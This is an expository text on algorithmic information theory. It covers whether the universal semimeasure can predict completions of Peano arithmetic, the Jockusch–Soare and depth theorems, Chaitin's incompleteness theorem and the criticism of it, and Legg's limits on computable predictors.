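Presburger arithmetic cannot express that a number is prime, which would require multiplying two variables. Since a program can decide every sentence of the theory, $M$ predicts all the answers with a finite total loss. A program's weight in $M$ does not depend on its running time, so this holds even though Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic needs doubly exponential time on some sentences.

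Alfred Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order is complete and decidable, so it also has positive weight. Even with multiplication, its formulas cannot pick out the whole numbers among the reals, so they cannot describe computations on whole numbers.

Because PA can describe computations, the Gödel–Rosser theorem implies that none of its completions is computable. Each completion therefore has weight zero under $M$, and the total loss of $M$ on its verdicts grows without bound.

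### True arithmetic is out of reach of every definable prior

The first three steps of the search proof use only the fact that $M$ is a semimeasure. Let $P$ be any semimeasure that gives a sequence $X$ positive weight, and choose the prefix $X_k$ and a threshold $t$ as before. Then, for every $n \geq k$, exactly one extension of $X_k$ of length $n+1$ has probability greater than $t$ under $P$, and its last bit is the bit of $X$ for sentence $n$. Anyone who can compare the values of $P$ with $t$ can therefore compute $X$, however hard those comparisons are.

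$P$ is arithmetically definable if some formula of arithmetic expresses "$P(x)>q$" for strings $x$ and fractions $q$, both coded as numbers. For $M$, the formula states that the estimate for $x$ exceeds $q$ at some stage. Limit-computable priors need more quantifiers because their estimates can fall as well as rise.

Patey describes the general link between formulas and computation, which goes back to Emil Post. A set of numbers is computable exactly when the set and its complement can each be defined by putting one "there exists" in front of a formula whose quantifiers are all bounded. Each further alternation between "there exists" and "for all" corresponds to one more level of halting oracle. The first oracle determines whether ordinary programs halt, the second determines whether programs that can consult the first oracle halt, and so on. The arithmetically definable priors include every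 prior that a program can compute with an oracle at any finite level.

If $P$ is arithmetically definable, the description of $X$ above can also be written as a formula. If $X$ were true arithmetic, some formula $T(n)$ would therefore hold exactly when $n$ is the number of a true sentence, which Tarski's theorem on truth rules out. For any formula $T$, some sentence $D$ is equivalent to "$T$ does not hold of the number of $D$". So $T$ fails to hold of the number of $D$ if $D$ is true and holds of it if $D$ is false, and either way $T$ does not define truth. Hence no arithmetically definable prior gives true arithmetic positive weight.

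A limit-computable prior can, however, put all its probability on a false completion, such as the one that the accept-if-consistent procedure produces. True arithmetic is not definable in arithmetic, but this completion is, so it must contain false sentences.

### All completions at once

Although each completion has weight zero, the set of all completions could still have positive weight. Levin warned in 1971 that the theorem on single sequences does not prove that coin tosses never help with a problem no program can solve. Some problems have many solutions and require only one. For example, no program can print an uncomputable sequence, but tossing a coin for each bit does so with probability 1, because only countably many sequences are computable.

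A set of sequences is negligible if every program with access to coin tosses has probability zero of printing a member. For a closed set, this means weight zero under $M$. Bienvenu and Porter show that the probability is still zero if the program is chosen after seeing the infinite run of tosses, because each program contributes probability zero and there are only countably many programs.

**Jockusch–Soare theorem (1972).** The set of completions of PA is negligible.

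Total extensions of the universal partial predicate $u$ are easier to handle than completions, and proving the theorem for them is enough because a single program translates every completion into a total extension. The proof fixes an initial sequence of tosses after which success is very likely, then takes a vote over the possible continuations.

Suppose that a program $F$ prints a total extension of $u$ with probability $p>0$, however small. Then some finite run of tosses $\sigma$ is such that $F$ succeeds on more than 90 per cent of the continuations of $\sigma$. Cover the successful toss sequences with non-overlapping blocks, each consisting of all the continuations of one finite run. By a standard fact of measure theory, we can choose the blocks so that their total probability is less than $p/0.9$. If $F$ succeeded on at most 90 per cent of every block, its overall probability of success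 would be at most 0.9 times that total, which is less than $p$. So $F$ succeeds on more than 90 per cent of at least one block, and we take $\sigma$ to be the run that starts that block.

The next program stores $\sigma$ and computes a bit $h(n)$ for each $n$:

1. Simulate $F$ on more and more continuations of $\sigma$, for longer and longer.
2. Keep a tally of the share of continuations on which $F$ has printed 0 as bit $n$, and of the share on which it has printed 1.
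3. As soon as one share exceeds 45 per cent, output that bit.

The vote always ends, because $F$ prints an infinite sequence on more than 90 per cent of the continuations, so at least one of the two values eventually appears on more than 45 per cent. The first value that the simulation finds on more than 45 per cent becomes $h(n)$. If $u(n)$ has a value, every successful continuation prints it, so the other value appears on less than 10 per cent and $h(n)=u(n)$. If $u(n)$ has no value, both values may pass 45 per cent, and either is acceptable. So $h$ is a computable total extension of $u$, which cannot exist.

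The vote would not work directly on completions, because the winning verdicts could contradict each other. Suppose that PA leaves two sentences $s$ and $t$ completely open, and that there are three equally likely completions. One accepts both sentences, one accepts only $s$, and one accepts only $t$. A majority then accepts $s$ and a majority accepts $t$, but a majority rejects "$s$ and $t$". Political theorists call this problem the discursive dilemma. Total extensions of $u$ avoid it because each undefined value can be filled in independently of the others.

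The theorem implies that the total probability $M$ assigns to the length-$n$ prefixes of completions tends to zero as $n$ grows, although the voting proof does not bound how quickly.

Levin sketches another proof of the same theorem, using a result that Frank Stephan published in 2006. A Martin-Löf random sequence passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind, and an infinite run of coin tosses is Martin-Löf random with probability 1. Stephan proved that if a program can compute a completion of PA from a Martin-Löf random sequence, then some program can compute the halting problem from that sequence. The halting problem is a single uncomputable sequence, so by the 1956 theorem the probability that a program can compute it from coin tosses is zero. The probability that a program can compute a completion of PA from them is therefore also zero.

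If a set is not negligible, some program prints a member of it with positive probability. However small that probability is, storing a suitable $\sigma$ raises it above 90 per cent, or above any other level short of certainty. Levin's dissertation adds that the number of bits the improved program prints can grow nearly in proportion to the number of tosses it reads.

### Other ways to write PA as a sequence

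A sequence can record what PA proves without being a completion, and its weight depends on what each bit has to express.

| What the sequence records | Weight under $M$ |
|---|---|
| The theorems of PA, written out in the order in which a search finds their proofs | Positive |
| 1 for each theorem, 0 for every other sentence | Zero |
| 1 for each theorem, any bits elsewhere | Positive |
| 1 for each theorem, 0 for each sentence that PA refutes, any bits elsewhere | Zero |

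The list of theorems in order of proof is computable, because a program can go through all proofs and write down each conclusion, so $M$ learns to continue it with finite total loss. Every theorem eventually appears in the list, but a reader can never rule out that a sentence missing so far will appear later.

A program that could compute the sequence with 1 for each theorem of PA and 0 for every other sentence could also complete PA. It would go through the sentences in order and use the sequence to check whether PA proves that a sentence $s$ contradicts the earlier decisions, accepting $s$ only if it does not. By the Gödel–Rosser theorem, no program can compute a consistent completion of PA, so the sequence is uncomputable. Because it is a single uncomputable sequence, its weight is zero.

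If we require a sequence to have a 1 for every theorem and allow either bit for every other sentence, the sequence 1111… qualifies. It is computable, so the set of qualifying sequences has positive weight. But the sequence is worthless as a theory, since it accepts both "$0=0$" and "$0=1$". A predictor can therefore meet the requirement without distinguishing between sentences.

If we also require 0 for every refutable sentence, the set becomes negligible. Let $Y$ be any sequence with a 1 for every theorem and a 0 for every refutable sentence. The bits of $Y$ at the sentences $s_n$, which mean "$u(n)=1$", form a total extension of $u$, just as they do for a completion. If a coin-tossing program printed such a $Y$ with positive probability, its bits at the $s_n$ would give a total extension with positive probability, which the voting proof rules out.

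This result is stronger than the theorem for completions. The set contains every completion, along with many sequences that are not consistent theories, because its members may answer the undecided sentences in any way. For example, if PA leaves both "$s$ and $t$" and $s$ undecided, a member may accept the first and reject the second. Accepting everything PA proves and rejecting everything it refutes already has probability zero, even when every other answer is free, so the difficulty does not come from keeping infinitely many decisions consistent with each other.

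The argument works for any consistent theory that can prove the results of finite computations, not just PA. Robinson arithmetic, which has basic axioms for addition, multiplication and order but no induction, is strong enough. The result also extends to stronger theories. If set theory is consistent, each of its completions contains a completion of PA, made up of its sentences about natural numbers, so a program that completed set theory with positive probability would also complete PA with positive probability.

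### A theory that coin tosses can complete

Random choices complete Levin's artificial theory $R$ with probability 99 per cent. He explains the idea behind it using strings that no program of half their length can print. No program can produce longer and longer strings of this kind, but rolling dice easily does. A theory can require its completions to be similarly irregular.

The language of one such theory has no numbers, only basic statements $A_0,A_1,A_2,\dots$ that we can combine with "and", "or" and "not". A completion decides whether each $A_i$ is true, and those decisions determine every other sentence. To build the axioms, we list all programs with 0/1 outputs as $\varphi_0,\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ and run each $\varphi_e$ on the inputs $0,1,\dots,e+7$. If it halts on all of them, we add an axiom stating that $A_0,\dots,A_{e+7}$ do not have exactly the truth values that $\varphi_e$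 printed. For example, if $\varphi_0$ prints eight 1s, the axiom is "$A_0,\dots,A_7$ are not all true".

No completion of this theory is computable. If one were, some program $\varphi_e$ would print its truth values for all the basic statements, and the axiom for $\varphi_e$ would contradict the first $e+8$ of those values. So, as with PA, no program can list axioms for a completion either.

Now toss a coin for each $i$, and add $A_i$ for heads or its negation for tails. The axiom for $\varphi_e$ excludes one pattern of $e+8$ tosses, which has probability $2^{-(e+8)}$. The probability of violating any axiom at all is therefore at most

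$$\frac1{256}+\frac1{512}+\frac1{1024}+\dots=\frac1{128},$$

which is less than 1 per cent. With probability above 99 per cent, the choices are consistent with every axiom and complete the theory. Each individual completion is uncomputable and has weight zero under $M$, but together they have positive weight.

Taking a vote on each $A_i$ gives a computable sequence that violates one of the axioms. This is not a contradiction, because each axiom of $R$ excludes only one of at least eight combinations of truth values and does not fix any single value. Nearly all runs of the tosses can avoid that combination while disagreeing about every statement in it. For $u$, each requirement fixes one bit, so all successful runs agree on that bit and the vote preserves it.

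The probability that the tosses complete this theory lies between 127/128 and 1, but no program can compute it to every desired accuracy. This follows from a lemma that Bienvenu and Porter prove: if an effectively closed set has positive, computable probability under a computable measure, it has a computable member. Suppose we could compute the total probability of success. For each finite string of tosses, we can approximate from above the probability that the tosses begin with it and go on to succeed, by discarding continuations as new axioms exclude them. If we knew the total, we could also approximate these probabilities from below, as in Hutter's argument about measures. A program could then keep extending a string so that success still had positive probability, and it would print a completion of $R$, which no program can do.

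The tosses that complete $R$ come from the uniform measure, which is computable. $M$ dominates a wider class of priors, but the single sequences with positive weight under $M$ are the same as those with positive weight under some computable measure, namely the computable ones. For sets of sequences, however, Bienvenu and Porter prove that some effectively closed set has probability zero under every computable measure and positive weight under $M$. A coin-tossing program can print a member of this set with positive probability, but any program that does so also has a positive probability of printing only finitely many bits. The completions of PA have weight zero even when such programs are allowed.

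## 1974–2006: What a finite program can prove and predict

The universal semimeasure $M$ combines programs of every length. A single program's fixed length limits what it can do, even on problems that longer programs can solve. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found such a limit for programs that prove theorems. In 2006 the computer scientist Shane Legg adapted Chaitin's argument to programs that predict.

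### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a finite string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts without using input or coin tosses. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity close to a million bits. A different programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

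Most strings are complex, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than $2^{k+1}$ programs have length $k$ or less, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than $2^{k+1}$ strings have complexity $k$ or less.

No program can compute $K$. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, find the first with complexity above a million, and print it. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts its high complexity. Chaitin (1971), in *Computational Complexity and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, compares his argument with Berry's paradox, which concerns the first number that nobody can name in fewer than a billion words, even though that description names it in far fewer.

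Upper bounds on $K$ are easy to confirm, since we can run a program and watch it print $x$. A lower bound such as "$K(x)>k$" is harder to confirm, because it means no program of length $k$ or less ever prints $x$, and some of those programs may run forever.

### Chaitin's theorem

**Chaitin's theorem.** Let $T$ be a consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list. Then there is a number $c$ such that $T$ does not prove "$K(x)>c$" for any string $x$.

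To see why, suppose that a 5,000-bit program lists the theorems of $T$ and that the instructions for searching and printing take another 1,000 bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the 5,000-bit figure as an illustration for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

1. Let $c=6{,}100$. Levin's doubled code writes this number in 28 bits.
2. Consider the program that lists the theorems of $T$ until it finds one of the form "$K(x)>6{,}100$", then prints that $x$ and halts. Its length is 6,028 bits.
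3. If $T$ had such a theorem, the program would print some $x$, so $K(x)$ would be at most 6,028 and the theorem would be false.
4. $T$ can verify any finite computation, including this one, so it would also prove that $K(x)$ is at most 6,028. It would then be inconsistent.

$c$ only has to exceed the length of the program, which grows like $2\log_2 c$ as $c$ increases. So $c$ can be just slightly larger than the combined length of the program that lists $T$ and the search instructions. For natural choices of theory and programming language, *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates that $c$ is at most 100,000.

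In the example, all but a fraction $2^{-899}$ of 7,000-bit strings have complexity above 6,100, but $T$ cannot prove this for any of them. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that a program can compute a suitable $c$ from $T$, but no program can compute, from every such $T$, a string $x$ for which "$K(x)>c$" is true and unprovable. Rosser's method, by contrast, constructs an explicit unprovable sentence from the axioms.

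We can find such an $x$ by tossing a coin $n$ times, and then add "$K(x)\ge n-1000$" to PA as a new axiom. The axiom is false with probability at most $2^{-1000}$, and for large $n$ PA cannot prove it. In *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013) asked whether such axioms lead to interesting new theorems. They proved that if a random axiom has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of being false, but probability greater than $\varepsilon$ of implying a particular sentence $\varphi$, then PA already proves $\varphi$. This is because PA can prove that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the possible axioms are false. If more than that share imply $\varphi$, at least one of those must be true, and $\varphi$ follows whichever one it is.

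So coin tosses easily produce some unprovable truth, but they do not help prove a sentence chosen in advance. Similarly, they cannot produce a particular uncomputable sequence with positive probability.

### Whether c measures the strength of a theory

Chaitin drew a broader conclusion from his theorem. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, measured the difficulty of proving theorems by the number of bits of axioms assumed. Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, argued that axioms cannot yield a theorem containing more information than they do, just as ten pounds of axioms could not yield a twenty-pound theorem. On this view, $c$ measures a theory's power.

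The principle is false as a statement about the complexity of sentences. Calude and Jürgensen point out in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* that PA proves $n+1=1+n$ for every number $n$. There is no upper limit on the length of the shortest programs that print these numbers, so PA has theorems of arbitrarily high complexity. In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Raatikainen (1998) thinks the metaphor confuses the complexity of a sentence with the complexity that the sentence attributes to a string.

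The objection to $c$ as a measure of strength goes back to van Lambalgen's *Algorithmic information theory* (1989). According to Raatikainen, van Lambalgen argued that infinitely many theories of different strengths between PA and set theory have the same smallest possible $c$. He added that nobody knew whether the smallest $c$ was larger for set theory than for PA.

Raatikainen replied that this last question has no answer until we fix a numbering of programs. He measures complexity by a program's position in a list instead of its length. Under some numberings, the smallest $c$ is zero for ZFC and for every weaker theory down to Robinson arithmetic. For any bound we choose, there is also a numbering under which a theory whose axioms have complexity 1 proves that some number has complexity above that bound. He concedes that these numberings are bizarre, but doubts that any one numbering is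 the natural one.

Comparing a strong theory with a weak one shows the same thing without a strange numbering. Second-order arithmetic is strong enough to develop nearly all ordinary mathematics. Let $m$ be the largest number for which it proves "$K(x)>m$" for some $x$, and add one such sentence to Robinson arithmetic. Second-order arithmetic proves everything the new theory proves, so the new theory's limit is also $m$, although it has no induction and proves hardly any mathematics. If we instead add a true sentence with a higher bound, the weak theory gets a higher limit than the strong one. Raatikainen makes this comparison by adding a finite list of statements that certain programs never halt, but a single sentence about $K$ is enough.

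The length of a theory's axioms does not measure its strength either. Raatikainen notes that the axioms of primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory, appear to be more complex than those of ZFC. Chaitin's proof uses the length of a program that lists $T$ only to find a $c$ that is large enough, and the smallest such $c$ may be much smaller.

Raatikainen also proposed that the smallest $c$ comes exactly from the first program that never halts although $T$ cannot prove this, but that condition is not quite enough. $T$ may be able to prove that such a program would print 123 if it printed anything, and then the program does not stop $T$ from proving that other strings are complex. A program blocks every such proof only if $T$ cannot restrict its output at all, and Bienvenu and colleagues construct one with a fixed-point argument.

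In a simple version, the program $p$ searches for a proof in PA that $p$ does not print some string $x$, and prints that $x$ if it finds one. A standard theorem by Stephen Kleene lets a program refer to its own text. If the search succeeded, PA would also prove that $p$ prints $x$, and so would be inconsistent. So for every $x$, it is consistent with PA that $p$ prints $x$. If $p$ has $k$ bits, PA therefore cannot prove "$K(x)>k$" for any $x$.

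Later attempts to repair Chaitin's principle changed the measure of complexity. In 2005 Calude and Jürgensen proposed subtracting a sentence's length from its complexity, so that long but routine theorems such as $n+1=1+n$ would score low. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, refutes this with sentences of the form "if $0=1$, then $S$", where $S$ can be any sentence. Every theory proves all of them, but their scores differ from that of $S$ by at most a constant.

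Salehi also shows that an integer-valued measure can satisfy the principle only if it takes finitely many values. A contradiction implies every sentence, so it must have the highest value, and a tautology must have the lowest. Infinitely many theories of arithmetic would then share a value. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, offers a different defence, but Salehi observes that it supports only a much weaker principle. Chaitin himself had weakened his claim in 1992, saying that axioms of complexity $N$ cannot prove that a specific object has complexity much greater than $N$, which is essentially his theorem.

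### Legg's limits on predictors

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a short computable predictor could come close to the generality of Solomonoff's method. His predictors are programs that always halt and output a guess for the next bit rather than a probability. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The complexity of a computable infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

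For every predictor $p$, there is a computable sequence on which all of $p$'s guesses are wrong, and the complexity of this sequence exceeds that of $p$ by at most a constant. The sequence comes from Putnam's construction, and the bound holds because the program that prints it is $p$ plus a fixed set of instructions.

A short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, the predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence of a million random bits followed by 0s forever. But no short predictor can learn every sequence up to a high complexity.

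**The shortest predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ has complexity of about $n$.** Such predictors exist, and the shortest has between $n$ and $n+2\log_2 n$ bits, give or take a constant. The lower bound follows from the previous theorem, which shows that every predictor $p$ fails to learn some sequence whose complexity exceeds that of $p$ by at most a constant. If $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, the sequence it fails to learn must have complexity above $n$, so $p$ must have complexity of at least about $n$.

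To construct a predictor of this length, let $h$ be the number of programs of length $n$ or less that print infinite sequences, and store $h$ in the predictor. After $k$ observed bits, it works as follows:

1. Run all programs of length $n$ or less in parallel until $h$ of them have printed at least $k+1$ bits.
2. Keep those whose first $k$ bits match the observations.
3. Guess the next bit of the first one left in alphabetical order, or 0 if none is left.

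The first step always ends because $h$ programs print forever. Some of the first $h$ to reach $k+1$ bits may later stop, so early guesses can be wrong. But only finitely many programs have length $n$ or less, so when $k is large enough, all those that eventually stop do so before reaching $k+1$ bits. The remaining $h$ programs print finitely many sequences, and a long enough prefix distinguishes the correct one. For $n=1000$, the number $h$ takes at most 1,001 bits, or about 1,021 in a code that marks its own end.

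Legg also showed that for every $n$, there is a single sequence of complexity about $n$ on which every predictor shorter than $n$ bits makes infinitely many mistakes. He combines these predictors into one that at each step follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes. A program can do this if it stores the number of valid predictors, which takes about $n$ bits. He then chooses the sequence to make the combined predictor wrong at every step, so the predictor it follows makes a mistake each time. Because there are only finitely many predictors and it always follows one with the fewest mistakes, all of them make infinitely many mistakes.

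These sequences are extremely slow to compute. If some program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence within $2^n$ steps for all large $n$, one fixed predictor learns it. After seeing $n$ bits, this predictor runs every program of length $n$ or less for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts the next bit printed by the first program that matches the bits so far. Any other computable time limit works too, if we build it into the predictor. So if only complex predictors can learn a sequence, every computable limit on the time needed to compute it is complex.

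For every suitable formal system $F$, there is a number $m$ such that for $n>m$, $F$ cannot prove that any particular program learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to $n$. The proof follows Chaitin's. A program lists the theorems of $F$ until it finds one of the form "$p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$", then prints $p$. The length of this program is a constant that depends on $F$ plus about $2\log_2 n$ bits to write $n$, so the complexity of $p$ is at most that length. But a $p$ that learns all those sequences has complexity of at least about $n$, which is a contradiction for large $n$. Legg thinks that $m$ would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of $F$ and programming language, though he gives no calculation.

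Legg states the theorem for consistent systems, but the proof works only if the theorems it finds are true. Consistency is enough for Chaitin's theorem, because a finite computation refutes any false statement of the form "$K(x)>c$". A false claim about a predictor may have no such refutation. For example, a good predictor that $F$ can certify could be modified to search for a proof of a contradiction in PA before making any guesses. PA together with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, and it can prove that the search ends and the predictor then works. But the search never ends, so the predictor never makes a guess.

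This theorem limits what we can prove about predictors, but the predictors still exist. PA can prove that one of the $2^{n+1}$ possible values of $h$ in Legg's construction gives a predictor that works, but beyond some $n$ it cannot prove this of any particular value. If we add the correct value of $h$ as an axiom, we can prove that its predictor works, and the theory becomes about $n$ bits longer.

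Legg's theorem is weaker than his conclusion that we cannot discover very powerful predictors mathematically and that their development must become mainly experimental. Someone could write down a suitable predictor without being able to prove that it works, and weaker guarantees remain provable, such as the one for all sequences computable within a given time limit.

### Why M escapes these limits

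$M$ has a short definition but learns computable sequences of every complexity. Legg's lower bound does not apply to $M$, because no program computes its predictions, but it does apply to computable approximations of $M$. The program for each approximation is about as long as its rule for when to stop improving the estimates, so it fails to learn some sequence about as simple as that rule.

Every sequence in Legg's theorems is computable, so some long enough program learns to predict it. A longer program does not help with the completions of PA, because no completion is computable and the Jockusch–Soare theorem covers coin-tossing programs of every length.

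Chaitin's argument can show that no program lists the axioms of a completion of PA. PA proves by counting that, for every $c$, some string of $c+1$ bits has complexity above $c$. There are finitely many strings of that length, so for every $c$ a completion must contain "$K(x)>c$" for at least one of them. By Chaitin's theorem, no consistent theory that a program can list contains such a sentence for every $c$.

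But Chaitin's argument does not show that the completions are negligible, because coin tosses can produce a string of complexity greater than $c$ for every $c$. For each $c$, take the first $2c+20$ tosses as the string. The probability that its complexity is $c$ or less is below $2^{-(c+19)}$, so the probability of failing for at least one $c$ is below $2^{-18}$, or about one in 260,000. The vote on the values of $u$ shows that coin tosses still cannot complete PA.

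## 2002–2014: How fast the weight of the completions vanishes

The Jockusch–Soare theorem gives only a limit, and a total probability that tends to zero can stay above one half until $n$ reaches a billion. The theorem also covers only programs that toss coins, and mathematicians do not choose axioms that way. In a 1961 text, Gödel suggested that his own theorem does not prevent people from settling every clear yes-or-no question of mathematics. He thought that new axioms keep becoming evident to those who reflect on the meaning of the basic concepts, something "that a machine cannot imitate". Levin addressed both the rate of convergence and Gödel's suggestion in *Forbidden Information*, which he first wrote for a conference in 2002 and published in 2013.

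### Deep sets

For an effectively closed set $C$, let $C_n$ again be the set of length-$n$ prefixes of its members, and write $M(C_n)$ for their total probability. The set is negligible exactly when $M(C_n)$ tends to zero. Bienvenu and Porter call it deep if a program can also compute, for each $k$, a length $f(k)$ such that

$$M(C_{f(k)})\le 2^{-k}.$$

For a deep set, we can therefore take $k=20$ and calculate how long a prefix must be before the probability of printing one falls below one in a million.

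Only prefixes of actual members count towards $M(C_n)$. A program can easily find $n$ verdicts that $n$ steps of search do not refute, but a longer search may still refute them.

**Depth theorem.** The total extensions of $u$ form a deep set.

Bienvenu and Porter were the first to isolate this property. They found that the proof was implicit in Levin's work and in *Martin-Löf random and PA-complete sets* (Stephan, 2006).

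The proof describes a program that tracks where $M$ places its probability and then chooses outputs that make those strings disagree with $u$. Let $e$ be the program's number on the list $\varphi_0,\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ Kleene's recursion theorem allows the program to use $e$ in its own computation. Since $u(\langle e,x\rangle)=\varphi_e(x)$, the program's output on $x$ is the value of $u$ at position $\langle e,x\rangle$, and every total extension of $u$ must contain that value. The program therefore controls infinitely many positions of $u$.

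Divide all positions into consecutive blocks so that block $k$ contains $2^{k+1}$ controlled positions. Let $f(k)$ be the length of a string that reaches the end of block $k$. For every $k$ in parallel, the program works as follows:

1. Improve the lower estimates of $M$ for the strings of length $f(k)$. Wait until the strings that agree with every value of $u$ found so far in block $k$ have a total estimate of at least $2^{-k}$.
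2. Take a controlled position $y$ in the block that has no value yet. Divide the surviving strings into those with 0 at $y$ and those with 1 at $y$. The heavier half has at least $2^{-(k+1)}$.
3. Output the opposite bit at $y$, so that every string in the heavier half now disagrees with $u$. Return to step 1.

For $k=3$, the block has 16 controlled positions, and the program acts when the total estimated probability of the surviving strings reaches 1/8. Suppose this total reaches 0.130, with 0.085 on strings that have 1 at $y$. The program then outputs 0 at $y$. Estimates of $M$ never fall, so the 0.085 stays on strings that disagree with $u$.

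Each round removes probability at least 1/16. All strings of one length have total probability at most 1, so there are at most 16 rounds, and the program never runs out of controlled positions. After the last round it waits in step 1 forever, because the total probability of the surviving strings never reaches 1/8 again. Every prefix of a total extension is among those strings, so $M(C_{f(3)})\le 1/8$. For general $k$, the same argument gives at most $2^{k+1}$ rounds and a final bound of $2^{-k}$.

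The completions of PA are deep as well. A single program turns each completion into a total extension of $u$, using only the verdicts on $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_{n-1}$ to produce the first $n$ values. So, up to a constant factor, a coin-tossing program is no more likely to print all those verdicts correctly than to print $n$ correct values of an extension.

Depth is stronger than negligibility. Bienvenu and Porter show this by modifying the set of completions to get a set that is negligible but not deep. They start with a computable tree whose infinite paths are the completions. Its dead ends are strings that a search has shown to be inconsistent. To each dead end, they attach a copy of the tree of prefixes of completions. The new set contains the completions themselves and completions with a finite string of useless bits in front. It is still negligible, because deleting the useless bits leaves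 a completion.

But every string in the original computable tree is now a prefix of some member. For any computable $f$, a program can pick $k$ with probability about $1/k^2$, then find and print a string of length $f(k)$ from that tree. Since $1/k^2$ is eventually much larger than $2^{-k}$, the new set is not deep. Its weight tends to zero more slowly than any computable bound.

Bienvenu and Porter prove depth for five natural families besides the completions. One is the shift-complex sequences, in which every block of consecutive bits is complex in proportion to its length, up to a fixed constant. Coin tosses give complex prefixes, as in the earlier argument about Chaitin's theorem, but they also produce longer and longer runs of 0s, which are simple. So coin tosses alone don't produce a shift-complex sequence, and depth implies that no program can turn them into one with positive probability.

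### The rate is about 1/n

The depth proof gives an explicit rate once we choose a code for pairs. If $\langle e,x\rangle=2^e(2x+1)-1$, the controlled positions are evenly spaced, $2^{e+1}$ apart. Blocks 1 to $k$ contain $4+8+\dots+2^{k+1}$ controlled positions, which is less than $2^{k+2}$, so $f(k)$ is at most a constant times $2^k$. For the total extensions of $u$, it follows that

$$M(C_n)\le\frac{c}{n}$$

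for some constant $c$. Levin obtains essentially the same bound by another route, for programs that try to extend $u$ on all inputs of a given number of bits.

This decline is very slow compared with the probability of guessing each value separately. If half of the first million values of $u$ exist, tossing a coin for each one gets them all right with probability $2^{-500{,}000}$. A program can do much better by guessing how many of the values exist:

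1. Pick a number $d$ between 0 and $n$ at random.
2. Run the computations of the first $n$ values of $u$ in parallel until $d$ of them have halted.
3. Print the values found, with 0 in every other position.

If $d$ is correct, the program finds every value that exists, so its output is a prefix of a total extension. This happens with probability $1/(n+1)$, or about one in a million for a million values.

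$M$ combines programs for all lengths at once, so the program must also specify $n$. It can specify a power of two, $n = 2^k$, with probability about $1/k^2$, which adds a factor of about $1/(\log_2 n)^2$. So $M(C_n)$ lies between a constant times $1/(n(\log_2 n)^2)$ and a constant times $1/n$.

Levin's version of the lower bound applies to every nonempty effectively closed set. The program guesses the number of strings in $C_n$, rounded up to a power of two, instead of the number of values, so there are only $n+1$ possible guesses. It discards strings as they drop out of the tree until at most the guessed number remain, then prints one of them at random. If the guess is correct, at least half of the remaining strings are prefixes of members of the set. The weight of a nonempty effectively closed set therefore cannot vanish much faster than the weight of the total extensions of $u$.

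For the completions of PA, the upper bound depends on how late the sentences $s_n$ come in the list. If we write numbers in a form of binary notation, the position of $s_n$ is at most a power of $n$, and the bound becomes a constant divided by some fixed power of the number of verdicts.

These rates also limit how well $M$ can predict. A length-$n$ prefix of one total extension can't have more probability than all such prefixes combined, so the total log loss of $M$ on the first $n$ bits of any total extension is at least $\log_2 n$ minus a constant. On some extensions the loss is not much more than this. One example is the extension with 0 in every gap. To print its first $2^{20}$ bits, a program needs only the number of values that exist among them, written with 20 binary digits. This takes 42 bits in Levin's doubled code, and the number of digits also determines how many bits the program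 prints. The total loss of $M$ on these bits is therefore at most 42 plus the length of a fixed program. The loss grows without bound, as it must for an uncomputable sequence, but far more slowly than on Putnam's sequence $z$, where $M$ loses at least one bit at every step.

The constant in the upper bound matters for individual programs. A program with a 1,000-bit code has weight $2^{-1000}$, so dominance does not restrict it until $n$ is around $2^{1000}$. Such a program can store a count of several hundred digits and print more than $2^{400}$ values of a total extension without error. A longer count would let it print more correct values, but no finite program can store enough for all $n$.

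### Random sequences that compute a completion

Coin tosses yield a completion with probability zero, but some exceptional sequences contain enough information to compute one. The best-known example is Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a universal program halts when fed coin flips. The programs mark their own end, so a program of $\ell$ bits contributes $2^{-\ell}$ to Ω if it halts.

The first $n$ binary digits of Ω determine which programs of up to $n$ bits halt. We run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that have halted until the sum reaches the number given by the $n$ digits. The sum is now less than $2^{-n}$ short of Ω. Any program of up to $n$ bits that halted later would add at least $2^{-n}$, so no such program exists. Ω therefore computes the halting problem, and the halting problem computes a completion of PA.

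Ω is also Martin-Löf random, so it passes every Martin-Löf test. Such a test consists of sets $V_0,V_1,V_2,\dots$ of infinite sequences, where $V_k$ has probability at most $2^{-k}$. Given $k$, one program lists the finite strings whose continuations make up $V_k$. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every $V_k$. For example, if $V_k$ is the set of sequences that begin with $k$ heads, only the all-heads sequence fails.

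Klaus Ambos-Spies and Antonín Kučera asked whether a random sequence could compute a completion without also computing the halting problem. Stephan proved that it cannot, and Levin used this theorem in his own proof that the completions are negligible.

The converse is immediate, and *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) states the theorem as an equivalence. Bienvenu and Porter derive the hard direction from depth. Suppose a program $F$ computes a total extension of $u$ from a random sequence $X$. Let $V_k$ be the set of toss sequences from which $F$ prints $f(k)$ bits that form a prefix of a total extension. Then $X$ belongs to every $V_k$, and since $M$ dominates the output probabilities of $F$, the probability of $V_k$ is at most a constant times $2^{-k}$.

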